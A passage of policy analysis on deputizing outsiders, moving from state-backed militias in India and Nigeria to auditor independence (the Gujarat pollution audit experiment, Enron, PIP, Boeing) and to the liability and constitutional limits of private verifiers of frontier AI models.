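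In *Nandini Sundar & Ors. versus State of Chattisgarh* (2011), the Supreme Court of India rejected the defence that the special officers did not fight. The judges compared deaths among these officers with deaths in the regular forces. The state had lost 173 of its 3,000 to 4,000 special officers, or about 4–6%, and 538 of its roughly 45,000 to 50,000 regular personnel, or about 1%. These percentages are rough because the deaths occurred over several years and the size of each force changed. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the state's defence.

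The two-month training included 24 one-hour lessons on law, 12 on human rights and the constitution, and six on forensic science. The state preferred recruits who had completed five years of school, so some had presumably completed fewer. The judges did not believe such recruits could learn so much so quickly.

The Court found violations of two constitutional rights:

- **The right to life.** The state endangered the recruits, who in the Court's view could not give informed consent to the risks. It also endangered other villagers, because it gave guns to young men who might want revenge and asked them to decide who was a rebel.
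- **The right to equality.** The officers had the same duties as regular police and faced at least as much danger, but they had less education and training and received only an "honorarium". The Court also called the policy arbitrary, because it did not expect such recruits to be effective.

The judges added that a state cannot meet a permanent need for security with temporary forces only partly under its control. Even if the officers had been effective, that alone would not have made the policy constitutional.

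The ruling divided opinion. Khosla, in *Salwa Judum and the Supreme Court*, noted discomfort with its grand rhetoric, and a critic in Outlook India's *Can Courts Enforce Ideology* argued that special officers had worked well against insurgents in Punjab. The Court's reasoning about education is the most doubtful part of the ruling. Former rebels with little schooling later learned to plan operations with digital maps, which suggests that poor training and weak control were bigger problems than illiteracy.

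The Court ordered the state to stop using special officers against the Maoists, recover the officers' guns, protect the officers from reprisals, and prosecute crimes by Salwa Judum. It also told the central government to stop funding the officers. Former officers with clean records could still help with traffic and disaster relief.

### What the state did next

The Supreme Court of India had repeatedly asked both governments how they would recover the guns and received no answer. Former officers would remain targets for the Maoists, so they had good reason to keep their weapons. The court feared that they might turn on the security forces or live by robbery, and become a "third front" in the war.

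Chhattisgarh kept many of them. Within 45 days of the ruling, it issued an ordinance creating a new force of assistant constables, according to ThePrint's *Born out of ‘desperation’, DRG is first line against Maoists in Bastar*. Applicants took a physical test and an interview, and recruits trained for six months. Vajiram & Ravi's *Supreme Court Reviewing State Laws* says the law that followed kept auxiliaries out of direct combat. Yet the assistant constables trained with light machine guns, and police officers credit them with helping to build the District Reserve Guard (DRG), which a senior officer calls the region's "premium strike force".

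The DRG differs from the old force in more than name. By 2025, about 75–80% of its members had come through newer recruitment or directly from police stations. Its members train alongside other police. A senior officer told ThePrint that complaints of harassment fell after women joined.

Senior officers also give the DRG much of the credit for the Maoists' defeat. Security forces said they killed 287 Maoists in 2024, but some families say their dead relatives were not rebels. The People's Union for Civil Liberties, a rights group, alleged 11 cases of extrajudicial killing by the DRG that year. A police commander told Kumar that the force accounts for every bullet. Bela Bhatia, a human rights lawyer, asked whether the government had punished anyone in even one case.

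Sundar and her fellow petitioners argued that the new law was contempt of court and asked the judges to keep former special officers out of government service until someone had investigated the complaints against them. In *Nandini Sundar & Ors. versus State of Chattisgarh* (2025), the Supreme Court of India held in May that a legislature does not commit contempt merely by passing a law, and closed the case. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional, which would require a separate challenge.

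India's home minister declared the country free of Naxalites on 30 March 2026. The DRG still had around 5,000 members in August, and a district police chief told ThePrint that there was "no plan to phase out this force" (*Naxalism ‘wiped out’, Chhattisgarh DRG jawans now hunt hidden arms caches*). Its members now search for hidden weapons and watch former rebels. Central government forces have begun to leave the area (Choudhury 2026, *C’garh*).

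### Nigeria's Civilian Joint Task Force

In 2013, young men in Maiduguri, the capital of Borno State, began using sticks and machetes to catch suspected Boko Haram members, whom they handed to the army. Many wanted to protect their neighbourhoods and to protect themselves from soldiers, who had been arresting young men in large numbers with little evidence.

The group took its name from the army's Joint Task Force. It helped push Boko Haram out of most of Maiduguri within months and grew to more than 20,000 members. The state government trained and paid only a small minority of them. Boko Haram retaliated against towns and villages that supported the group, many of which had far less protection than the city.

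Working with the army also drew members into the army's crimes. Amnesty International reported that soldiers killed more than 600 people, mostly recaptured detainees, after Boko Haram attacked a barracks in Maiduguri in March 2014. Task force members had helped catch the detainees. Other members extorted money at checkpoints or sexually abused women in camps for displaced people.

Outside supervision did help with one abuse, the use of children. The United Nations publicly listed the group for it, and in 2017 the group's leaders signed a plan to stop. By mid-2019 the group had released more than 1,700 children. Disbanding the adults has been harder. The army and police took in some members, but most had no such job available.

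### Do militias make governments more violent?

Evidence from many countries links militias to abuse, but it does not establish how much of the abuse they cause. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell's 2015 paper, *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability*, used a database of 218 informal links between governments and militias in more than 60 countries from 1981 to 2007. A link counted as informal if the government did not officially acknowledge it. During the war in Darfur, for example, Sudan's government said it was disarming the Janjaweed militia, but its helicopters were allegedly bringing the group supplies.

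The study examined where these ties arise, using 3,270 observations, each covering one country in one year. Civil violence made the ties more likely, but 42% of the observations with informal militias came from countries that were not in armed conflict that year. Weak democracies were about three times as likely to have such ties as strong autocracies, and 1.4 times as likely as strong democracies.

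Aid from democracies was also associated with a higher chance of an informal tie, and aid from autocracies with a lower one. For a weak democracy with civil violence, the estimated chance was about 20% if it bordered a democracy and received no aid from democracies, and above 80% if it received a lot of such aid and was more than 1,500 kilometres from the nearest democracy. The second estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 50–90%. Carey and colleagues conclude that governments turn to militias partly because they could be punished for violence but have a good chance of hiding their part in it.

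They also cite a 2014 study by Mitchell, Carey and Butler, which found that militias increase the risk of state repression. But their own argument suggests that a government already planning to attack its opponents has more reason to recruit a militia, and such a government might have been just as violent without one. Researchers can adjust for war, poverty and type of government, but they cannot easily measure what leaders intend. Banning militias should save lives if they add to the violence, but if they mostly carry out violence that the government already wanted, the army may carry it out instead.

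The 2015 data also leave out officially recognized groups such as Convivir. *Risk Mitigation, Regime Security, and Militias* (Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell, 2016) examines groups with a recognized link to the state and explains them partly as a safeguard against military coups. A government that keeps an armed group to guard against coups may not want to disband it when an insurgency ends.

### What separated better outcomes from worse ones

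Peru's patrols did better mainly where villagers controlled them. Members often took turns on patrol and had to live among the people they policed, so a man who robbed or beat his neighbours would face them at the next assembly. By contrast, a Convivir answered to the people who formed it, and Chhattisgarh's police chose the special officers. Although Salwa Judum and Nigeria's task force both began with local people, villagers had little control over them once the groups grew and worked with government forces.

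Clear limits also helped. Most Peruvian patrols stayed near home and carried shotguns, which were more useful for defending a village than for attacking distant ones. Chhattisgarh's 2007 police law set no limit on the number of special officers and did not specify their training or duties. The colonial law of 1861 had allowed such appointments only during unrest that the ordinary police could not handle, and had required a magistrate to choose the officers from among local residents. Under the looser 2007 law, the force more than doubled in a year.

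All four groups had official supervisors, but few punished abuse. Chhattisgarh dismissed 1,200 special officers for absence and other indiscipline, yet it had opened criminal cases against only 22. Its police were unlikely to investigate raids on villages when government forces had taken part. India's central government paid 80% of the officers' wages but said it only approved their number. In Nigeria, pressure to release the children came from the United Nations, which did not depend on the task force to fight Boko Haram.

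Groups were easiest to disband in Peru because most patrol members had kept farming. Full-time fighters need another income, protection from revenge and a reason to give up their guns. Hiring them as police can meet all three needs, but it can also put people who have committed crimes into permanent government jobs. A government that relies on a group for security will also hesitate to disband it, just as it might hesitate to shut down one of only two or three competent AI verifiers. Governments need to register weapons, set an end date and decide who will investigate complaints before they arm anyone, because they have much less power to impose those terms once the fighting starts.

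## Does it matter who chooses and pays the inspector?

Auditors report much more honestly when the companies they inspect neither choose nor pay them. In an experiment covering hundreds of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors who worked under such a system, with surprise checks on their readings, were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits. Frontier AI has few developers and few qualified auditors, so governments could copy some parts of the Gujarat design more easily than others.

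### The conflict and the usual reply

A developer that picks and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with another firm the next year, and every other auditor will see that happen. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act both leave the hiring to the developer.

Supporters of IVOs answer that a verifier has far more to lose by being lenient than by losing one client. Fathom, welcoming the FRONTIER Act, argued that verifiers would compete and that the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate in practice. Reputation should also discourage leniency, because a cautious corporate customer would put little trust in a certificate from a firm that passes everyone.

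Even so, Fathom thinks selection matters. It criticized OpenAI's blueprint for letting developers hire their own auditors instead of using licensed evaluators with protections for their financial independence. Anthropic's framework includes pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient evaluator.

The evidence is mixed on whether concern for their reputation keeps inspectors honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the report on the Gujarat experiment, mentions signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's unreliable audit market. It also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had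 more business at stake. Rating agencies depend heavily on their reputations, so the wish to protect a reputation may not be enough to outweigh the wish to keep a valuable client.

### When does a false pass pay?

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and knows that reporting it will cost her the client. Whether she gains by keeping quiet depends on three quantities:

- **R** is the value of keeping the client, including future fees and any other work.
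- **p** is the chance that someone exposes the false pass.
- **L** is what she loses if that happens, such as her licence, her other clients and any fines.

If she cares only about money, a false pass pays when R > p × L.

Suppose R is $5 million and L is $20 million. The auditor then does better by telling the truth only if p exceeds 25%. A government can raise p with back-checks, but a second inspector will also miss some faults. If a back-check catches 60% of false passes and nothing else would expose them, the government must back-check about 42% of audits, because 60% of 42% is about 25%.

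Now suppose a public body chooses the auditor and pays her from a central fund. The developer can no longer drop her, but it might still offer her consulting work or a job later, so let R fall to $0.5 million instead of zero. Then p has to exceed only 2.5%, and back-checking about 4% of audits is enough.

| Illustrative case | R | L | p must exceed | Audits to back-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $5 million | $20 million | 25% | 42% |
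| Developer chooses and pays; government revokes a licence half the time | $5 million | $10 million | 50% | 83% |
| Public body chooses and pays | $0.5 million | $20 million | 2.5% | 4% |

The IVO supporters' argument depends on L, the loss auditors fear, being large. That requires auditors to believe that the government will take away a licence. If they expect it to do so only half the time, L falls from $20 million to $10 million, and the government has to back-check twice as many audits. If L fell below about $8.3 million, even back-checking every audit would not deter a false pass.

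Paying auditors centrally would do little if the developer still chose them. An auditor would know that the developer might not choose her again the next year if she wrote a strict report.

The inequality also assumes that auditors decide deliberately whether to lie. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors closely involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. An auditor who has persuaded herself that a fault is minor may not respond to threats or rewards.

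### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution board.

The rules were strict on paper. An auditor who filed false reports could lose her certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry unsuccessfully asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board did not follow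 up on them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in and around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to stay under the old rules and made four changes for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
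3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this class themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

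Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. The auditors reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checkers found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checkers found only 19% in that range. A reading slightly under the limit lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 29% of readings as under the limit when they were actually over it.

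Under the new system, the share of false passes fell to about 5%. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, but back-checkers found 14% there, so some auditors apparently still adjusted their figures.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Because these firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, the result is also evidence against the view that auditors cannot help favouring a client.

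### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

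The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped these, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. A very dirty plant therefore had good reason to clean up once its auditor told the truth, while a plant slightly over the limit faced little risk of a severe penalty.

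Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions and include only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that it helped, but it began for every plant in the new system at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor to lie if there were no back-checks, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned. They followed the system for only two years and acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude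 with auditors.

### What happened after the researchers left

Gujarat adopted much of the design in 2015. The new guidelines required random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The board introduced software that matches auditors with plants, so neither its officials nor the auditors can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed fee.

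India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of the scheme's reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report, describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and data from the board's inspections and automatic monitors. The mismatches do not prove that anyone lied, because pollution varies from day to day. But the board did not question auditors about missing data, and it kept their reports from the public. CAG concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated".

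The board was also short of staff. The state abolished 223 of its posts in 2018, although the number of permits it had granted had more than tripled over about a decade. The blogger gulzar05 (2017) had predicted this kind of difficulty in *The plumbing of third party audits*. Committed researchers supervised the back-checks during the experiment, and the blogger doubted that a weak public agency could run two layers of audits on a large scale. CAG's chapter does not cover the back-checks, so it doesn't show whether they continued to work.

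Other Indian authorities have nevertheless stopped letting plants choose their own auditors. Odisha's state pollution board, OSPCB (2017), decided to select auditors at random for one class of plant and pay them itself, while charging the plants a fee. India's national rules on environmental audits also require random assignment, according to TaxTMI, a tax and law website.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

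The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows why the threat of losing everything may not deter the people who sign an audit. Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid huge debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had little reason to risk its reputation. But the Houston partners who ran the account had much more to gain from keeping Enron happy. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

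A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act gave the hiring decision to independent directors instead of managers, though the company still pays the auditor. It also created a national board to inspect auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change their audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

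These reforms did not guarantee good audits. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

Andersen's collapse also left only four firms big enough to audit the largest companies. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor instead of putting it on trial. Many observers thought the government was afraid of reducing the four firms to three.

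### PIP's breast implants

In the European Union, private firms called notified bodies certify many medical devices, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that seldom looked for deception, and deceived it.

PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and employees hid the silicone before the visits. TÜV never had an implant tested and never examined PIP's business records, which might have revealed the purchases of industrial silicone.

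French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, probably more than 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

An honest inspector who announces every visit and checks only what the company shows her can issue a false pass without knowing it. Assigning inspectors at random and paying them centrally would not prevent this. A 2017 EU regulation now requires notified bodies, the organizations that certify medical devices, to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples.

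### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, check on its behalf that aircraft meet its requirements, as AirInsight explains. These inspectors depend on Boeing for their salaries and careers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. In 2020, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed poor engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture.

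Some authorized representatives knew of problems and did not tell the FAA, which relied on these employees for information and so was unaware of some of the danger. According to Business Jet Traveler, one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

The FAA later took back part of the delegated work, the final approval of each new 737 MAX and 787 as fit to fly. This is a narrower question than whether the design is safe. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, the agency returned that power to Boeing's employees (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

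### Why kosher certification mostly works

Private inspection can work reasonably well even when the company chooses and pays the inspector. American food manufacturers hire private agencies to certify that their products meet Jewish dietary law. Fraud was common in the early twentieth century, especially in the sale of meat, but observant shoppers now widely trust the symbols of the leading agencies.

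The false-pass inequality helps explain the change. A big agency such as the Orthodox Union certifies thousands of plants, so keeping any one client is worth little to it. The chance of exposure is fairly high because inspectors often arrive unannounced and observant customers report anything suspicious. Agencies also watch each other, since a product that one certifies may contain ingredients that another has approved. An agency that other agencies stop trusting can lose much of its business.

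Kosher certification still misses some cheating. In 2013 a private investigator filmed the owner of Doheny Meats, a kosher butcher in Los Angeles, bringing in meat without his inspector's knowledge. The evidence that certification works is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because it consists mainly of customers' trust and the rarity of scandals. Nobody has repeated a random sample of kosher inspections, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

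AI verifiers would work under less favourable conditions, with only a few clients each. Ordinary users cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and they may never learn that a developer's internal safeguards are weak.

### Which parts would work for frontier AI?

Governments could easily stop developers from choosing their auditors. Random assignment would be less useful with, say, six developers and three auditors, because some auditors would lack the right skills or have a conflict of interest. A public body could instead choose from the qualified firms and publish its reasons. A lottery is not needed to keep the important feature of the Gujarat system, which is that the plant could not choose or dismiss its auditor.

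Auditors of a complex company also need time to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such settings. A fixed term of three years, for example, would let an auditor learn the company without having to please the developer to keep the job. There are so few developers, however, that she might hope to work for the same company afterwards. A ban of a few years on consulting for it or joining its staff would keep R low.

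Paying auditors from a central fund, as in Gujarat, should work well for frontier AI, because a levy on a handful of rich companies is simple to collect. The fund should cover all the auditor's costs, including AI credits like those OpenAI supplied to METR. A single flat fee would be riskier than in Gujarat, where the work was similar from plant to plant. If an AI auditor found something strange after spending her fee, she might not investigate further. The fund should therefore be able to pay for extra work without the developer's approval.

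**Back-checks** would be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. But two competent AI evaluators might disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, and the developer might have changed the model between their visits. Back-checks could be more reliable for narrower questions, such as whether a test gives the same result on a saved copy of the model, or whether the auditor examined the records she cites.

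The small number of audits is also a problem. If six developers each have one audit a year, back-checking 4% of audits means about one back-check every four years, and auditors might stop expecting any. Rechecking a few randomly chosen findings from every audit would be better.

A regulator could also plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices. For an AI audit, the regulator might arrange with a few of the developer's staff to place false entries in a copy of the monitoring records. This would measure the auditor's diligence without requiring agreement on how safe the model is, but the staff involved would have to keep the test secret.

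Private auditors should not do all the back-checking. If there are only three firms, each knows that a firm it criticizes today may review its work next year. Gujarat avoided this problem by using colleges that audited a different class of plant. In the United States, CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, could play a similar role.

Gujarat could pay auditors for accuracy because back-checks gave a number to compare with theirs. Few findings about AI safety can be checked against a number. Paying a bonus for each fault found would encourage auditors to report trivial ones, so regulators should probably reserve accuracy pay for tests with a clear answer, such as whether auditors find planted faults.

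A government that cannot do without an auditing firm needs penalties short of closing it. It could fine the firm, withhold its next assignment, or bar the individuals who signed a false report. Personal penalties would also apply to people like Andersen's Houston partners, who stood to gain more from a lenient audit than their firm did.

Developers also need a reason to act on honest audits. In Gujarat, truthful reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that risked losing their electricity if they didn't improve. The fines in Illinois's law may be too small to have a similar effect on a frontier developer.

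## Who answers when a deputized outsider errs or abuses its power?

A deputized outsider answers mainly to the government that licensed it and the company that hired it. It could pass a dangerous AI model, fail a safe one, or leak secrets it saw during an inspection. The public has weaker remedies and may never learn of a mistake.

### A dangerous model passes

Suppose an IVO approves a developer's safeguards against bioweapons, and a terrorist then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills hundreds of people. The families could sue the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could win against the IVO only by proving willful misconduct, so a merely careless IVO would owe them nothing.

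Ordinary American law is sometimes more generous to people who suffer physical harm. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. Courts are stricter about financial losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that accountants who carelessly approved false accounts did not owe damages to a lender who was not their client. The judges feared one mistake could expose an auditor to unlimited claims from strangers.

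European courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's breast implants, was liable to patients. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against the firm in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021, in a case involving about 2,700 women.

Victims would also struggle to sue the government that licensed the IVO. After a fire on a Boeing 707 killed most of the people on board in 1973, relatives and the airline sued the United States because the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the plane. The Supreme Court rejected their claims in 1984 because Congress had kept the government's immunity for policy choices such as how thoroughly to inspect.

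That leaves discipline by the regulator, which under the FRONTIER Act would generally have to revoke the IVO's licence. But the regulator first has to discover the mistake. A disaster would expose a wrongful pass, but one that led to no harm might never be discovered.

### A safe model fails

A developer knows immediately when a verifier fails its model, and it can afford lawyers. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could contest a suspension at a hearing and then in court.

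A fast appeal would help a developer more than suing a small IVO for damages. The bill would require an IVO only for developers with more than $5 billion in yearly revenue, or about $14 million a day. If an IVO carried $20 million of insurance, the policy would cover less than two days of such a company's revenue.

Appeals against private regulators can be slow. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that enforces American racing rules, suspended and fined the trainer Phil Serpe. The Federal Trade Commission heard his case on 1 May 2026, with a decision due by 30 June, according to TrueNicks' *Fifth Circuit Again Strikes Down HISA Enforcement Power*. The 60 days between the hearing and the deadline are longer than the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional suspension.

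An accusation can do damage before anyone rules on it. Two brokerage firms sued FINRA, the brokers' private regulator, in April 2026 after it publicly filed a disciplinary complaint against them. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, the brokerages say that a firm that processed trades for one of them ended the relationship and that another firm closed their chief executive's personal account. An AI developer's corporate customers might react just as quickly to a leaked draft of a bad assessment.

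Developers will appeal against harsh findings, but nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to appeal against lenient ones. A verifier would therefore learn that it can avoid legal fights by being lenient. Legislators could reduce this bias by letting employees and other evaluators ask the regulator to reopen cases where the developer passed.

### Secrets get out

A developer whose trade secrets leak can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A judge can order the person who took or disclosed the secrets to stop using them, and can award extra damages for willful and malicious conduct. If hackers stole the secrets from an IVO's servers, the developer's claim against the IVO would rest mainly on their contract and on negligence.

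Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year. This penalty mostly applies to government employees, so Congress would have to extend it to IVO staff. The government may also have to pay for its own disclosures. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company could seek compensation if an agency revealed data that the government had promised by law to keep confidential.

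The public is the likely victim when the leaked material is dangerous, such as a method for getting a model to design a pathogen. Nobody could sue before an attack, and afterwards it might be impossible to prove where the attacker found the method. Officials would also have good reason to say little, since criminals could learn from an announcement what to look for. An IVO should at least have to report a leak to the regulator and every affected developer within a day or two.

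### How much power can Congress give a private body?

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may use private bodies to help a government agency but may not let them govern on their own. The doctrine's best-known early case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A 1935 law had let large coal producers and miners' representatives agree on hours and wages for the whole industry, including smaller rivals. The Supreme Court struck it down because it gave private businesses power over their competitors.

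Congress tried again with boards of coal producers that could only propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission.

The Court applied the same test in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund for affordable service, and a private company helps calculate the payments. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company gave only non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. The FCC also appoints the company's board and approves its budget, according to the legal database Oyez.

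Federal appeals courts still disagree about private enforcers. In 2020, Congress gave the horse-racing authority power to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety. The Fifth Circuit struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not overrule the authority's policy choices. Congress then let the FTC change any of the rules. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* explains that all three appeals courts that considered the amended law agreed that this change fixed the rulemaking problem.

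The courts split over the authority's enforcement powers. It can investigate, search barns, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue for injunctions without the FTC's approval. The Sixth Circuit upheld these powers in December 2025 because the FTC can review penalties afresh and could write rules restraining the investigators.

In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers for a second time. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan's opinion, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan 2026), compares the authority to private car enthusiasts who stop and ticket speeding drivers. Even if the mayor could later cancel the fines, the enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law. A trainer who settles may never get a government decision.

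Later review can also leave a harsh penalty in place. Duncan describes a veterinarian who forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. After investigators searched the trailer, the authority fined him $5,000 and banned him for 14 months, although it conceded that he had bought the substance long before it was banned and had not tried to use it. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to hear his appeal.

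The Fifth Circuit better describes what happens to people before any official is involved, though the Sixth Circuit has a fair point that the FTC might supervise the authority well if it chose to. In May 2026, Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter in *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026).

### What courts have allowed FINRA to do

FINRA has fared better because the SEC has more control over it. According to Duncan, the SEC can enforce the securities rules itself, take away FINRA's role and remove its board members for cause. The FTC has no such powers over the horse-racing authority.

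FINRA has nevertheless lost the power to expel a firm immediately. It tried to expel Alpine Securities in a fast-track case, and in November 2024 an appeals court in Washington blocked any expulsion until the SEC had a chance to review it. Notice & Comment, a law blog, explains that expulsion forces a firm to close its securities business, so overturning the expulsion afterward would come too late. FINRA has since changed its rules to require SEC review before any expulsion.

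Alpine lost its wider challenge in 2026, when Judge Beryl Howell ruled that FINRA is a private organization and stressed that the SEC can review its decisions. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes a lawyer who represents brokers in other cases calling that review "symbolic at best". He argued that FINRA's proceedings leave the SEC with an incomplete record to review. An official reviewing an IVO's finding could have the same problem if the IVO had decided which tests to run and which results to keep.

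### An IVO that advises and one that decides

An IVO that only advises should survive a legal challenge. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would only advise, since the bill leaves lawsuits and suspensions to officials. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning might still threaten an IVO's right to demand records, because the judges treated investigation itself as a government power. But unlike the horse-racing authority, an IVO could not issue subpoenas or fine a developer that refused to hand over records. The government could also revoke the IVO's licence or order another assessment.

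An IVO that makes the decision itself would be more vulnerable. If a law barred a developer from releasing a model until an IVO certified it, a refusal would keep the model off the market before any official had considered the evidence, much as expulsion by FINRA once closed firms before the SEC could act. Congress could avoid this by requiring an official to adopt or reject each refusal within, say, ten days.

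That would satisfy more judges, but it might not make anyone more accountable. The FCC can check a private company's arithmetic fairly easily, but an agency with few AI specialists might approve every IVO finding without understanding it, and each side could blame the other for a mistake. The agency should publish how often it overrules IVOs, so that others can judge whether it really reviews their findings.

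The federal doctrine limits Congress, while state constitutions set their own limits on state legislatures. In 1997, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a foundation that could charge cotton growers for a campaign against the boll weevil. A state that let its IVOs make decisions instead of only advising might face a similar challenge.

### When does a private verifier count as the state?

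The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a developer can claim constitutional rights against a verifier only if the verifier counts as part of the government or acts for it. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the passenger railroad Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose because Congress had created it by a special law to serve public goals and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

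An IVO founded and run by private people would probably not meet that test. The Fifth Circuit found that the horse-racing authority did not, because private people incorporated it and the government does not choose its board. Its directors therefore do not have to be appointed the way the Constitution requires for federal officers. Berry (2026) of the Cato Institute disagrees, arguing in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that directors who hold government power must be appointed the same way as officials.

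Under these rulings, legislators can give the government too little control over an IVO or too much. If it has too little, judges may find that Congress gave public power to a private group. If it creates the IVO and appoints most of the board, the IVO may become part of the government and have to follow all the resulting rules on appointments.

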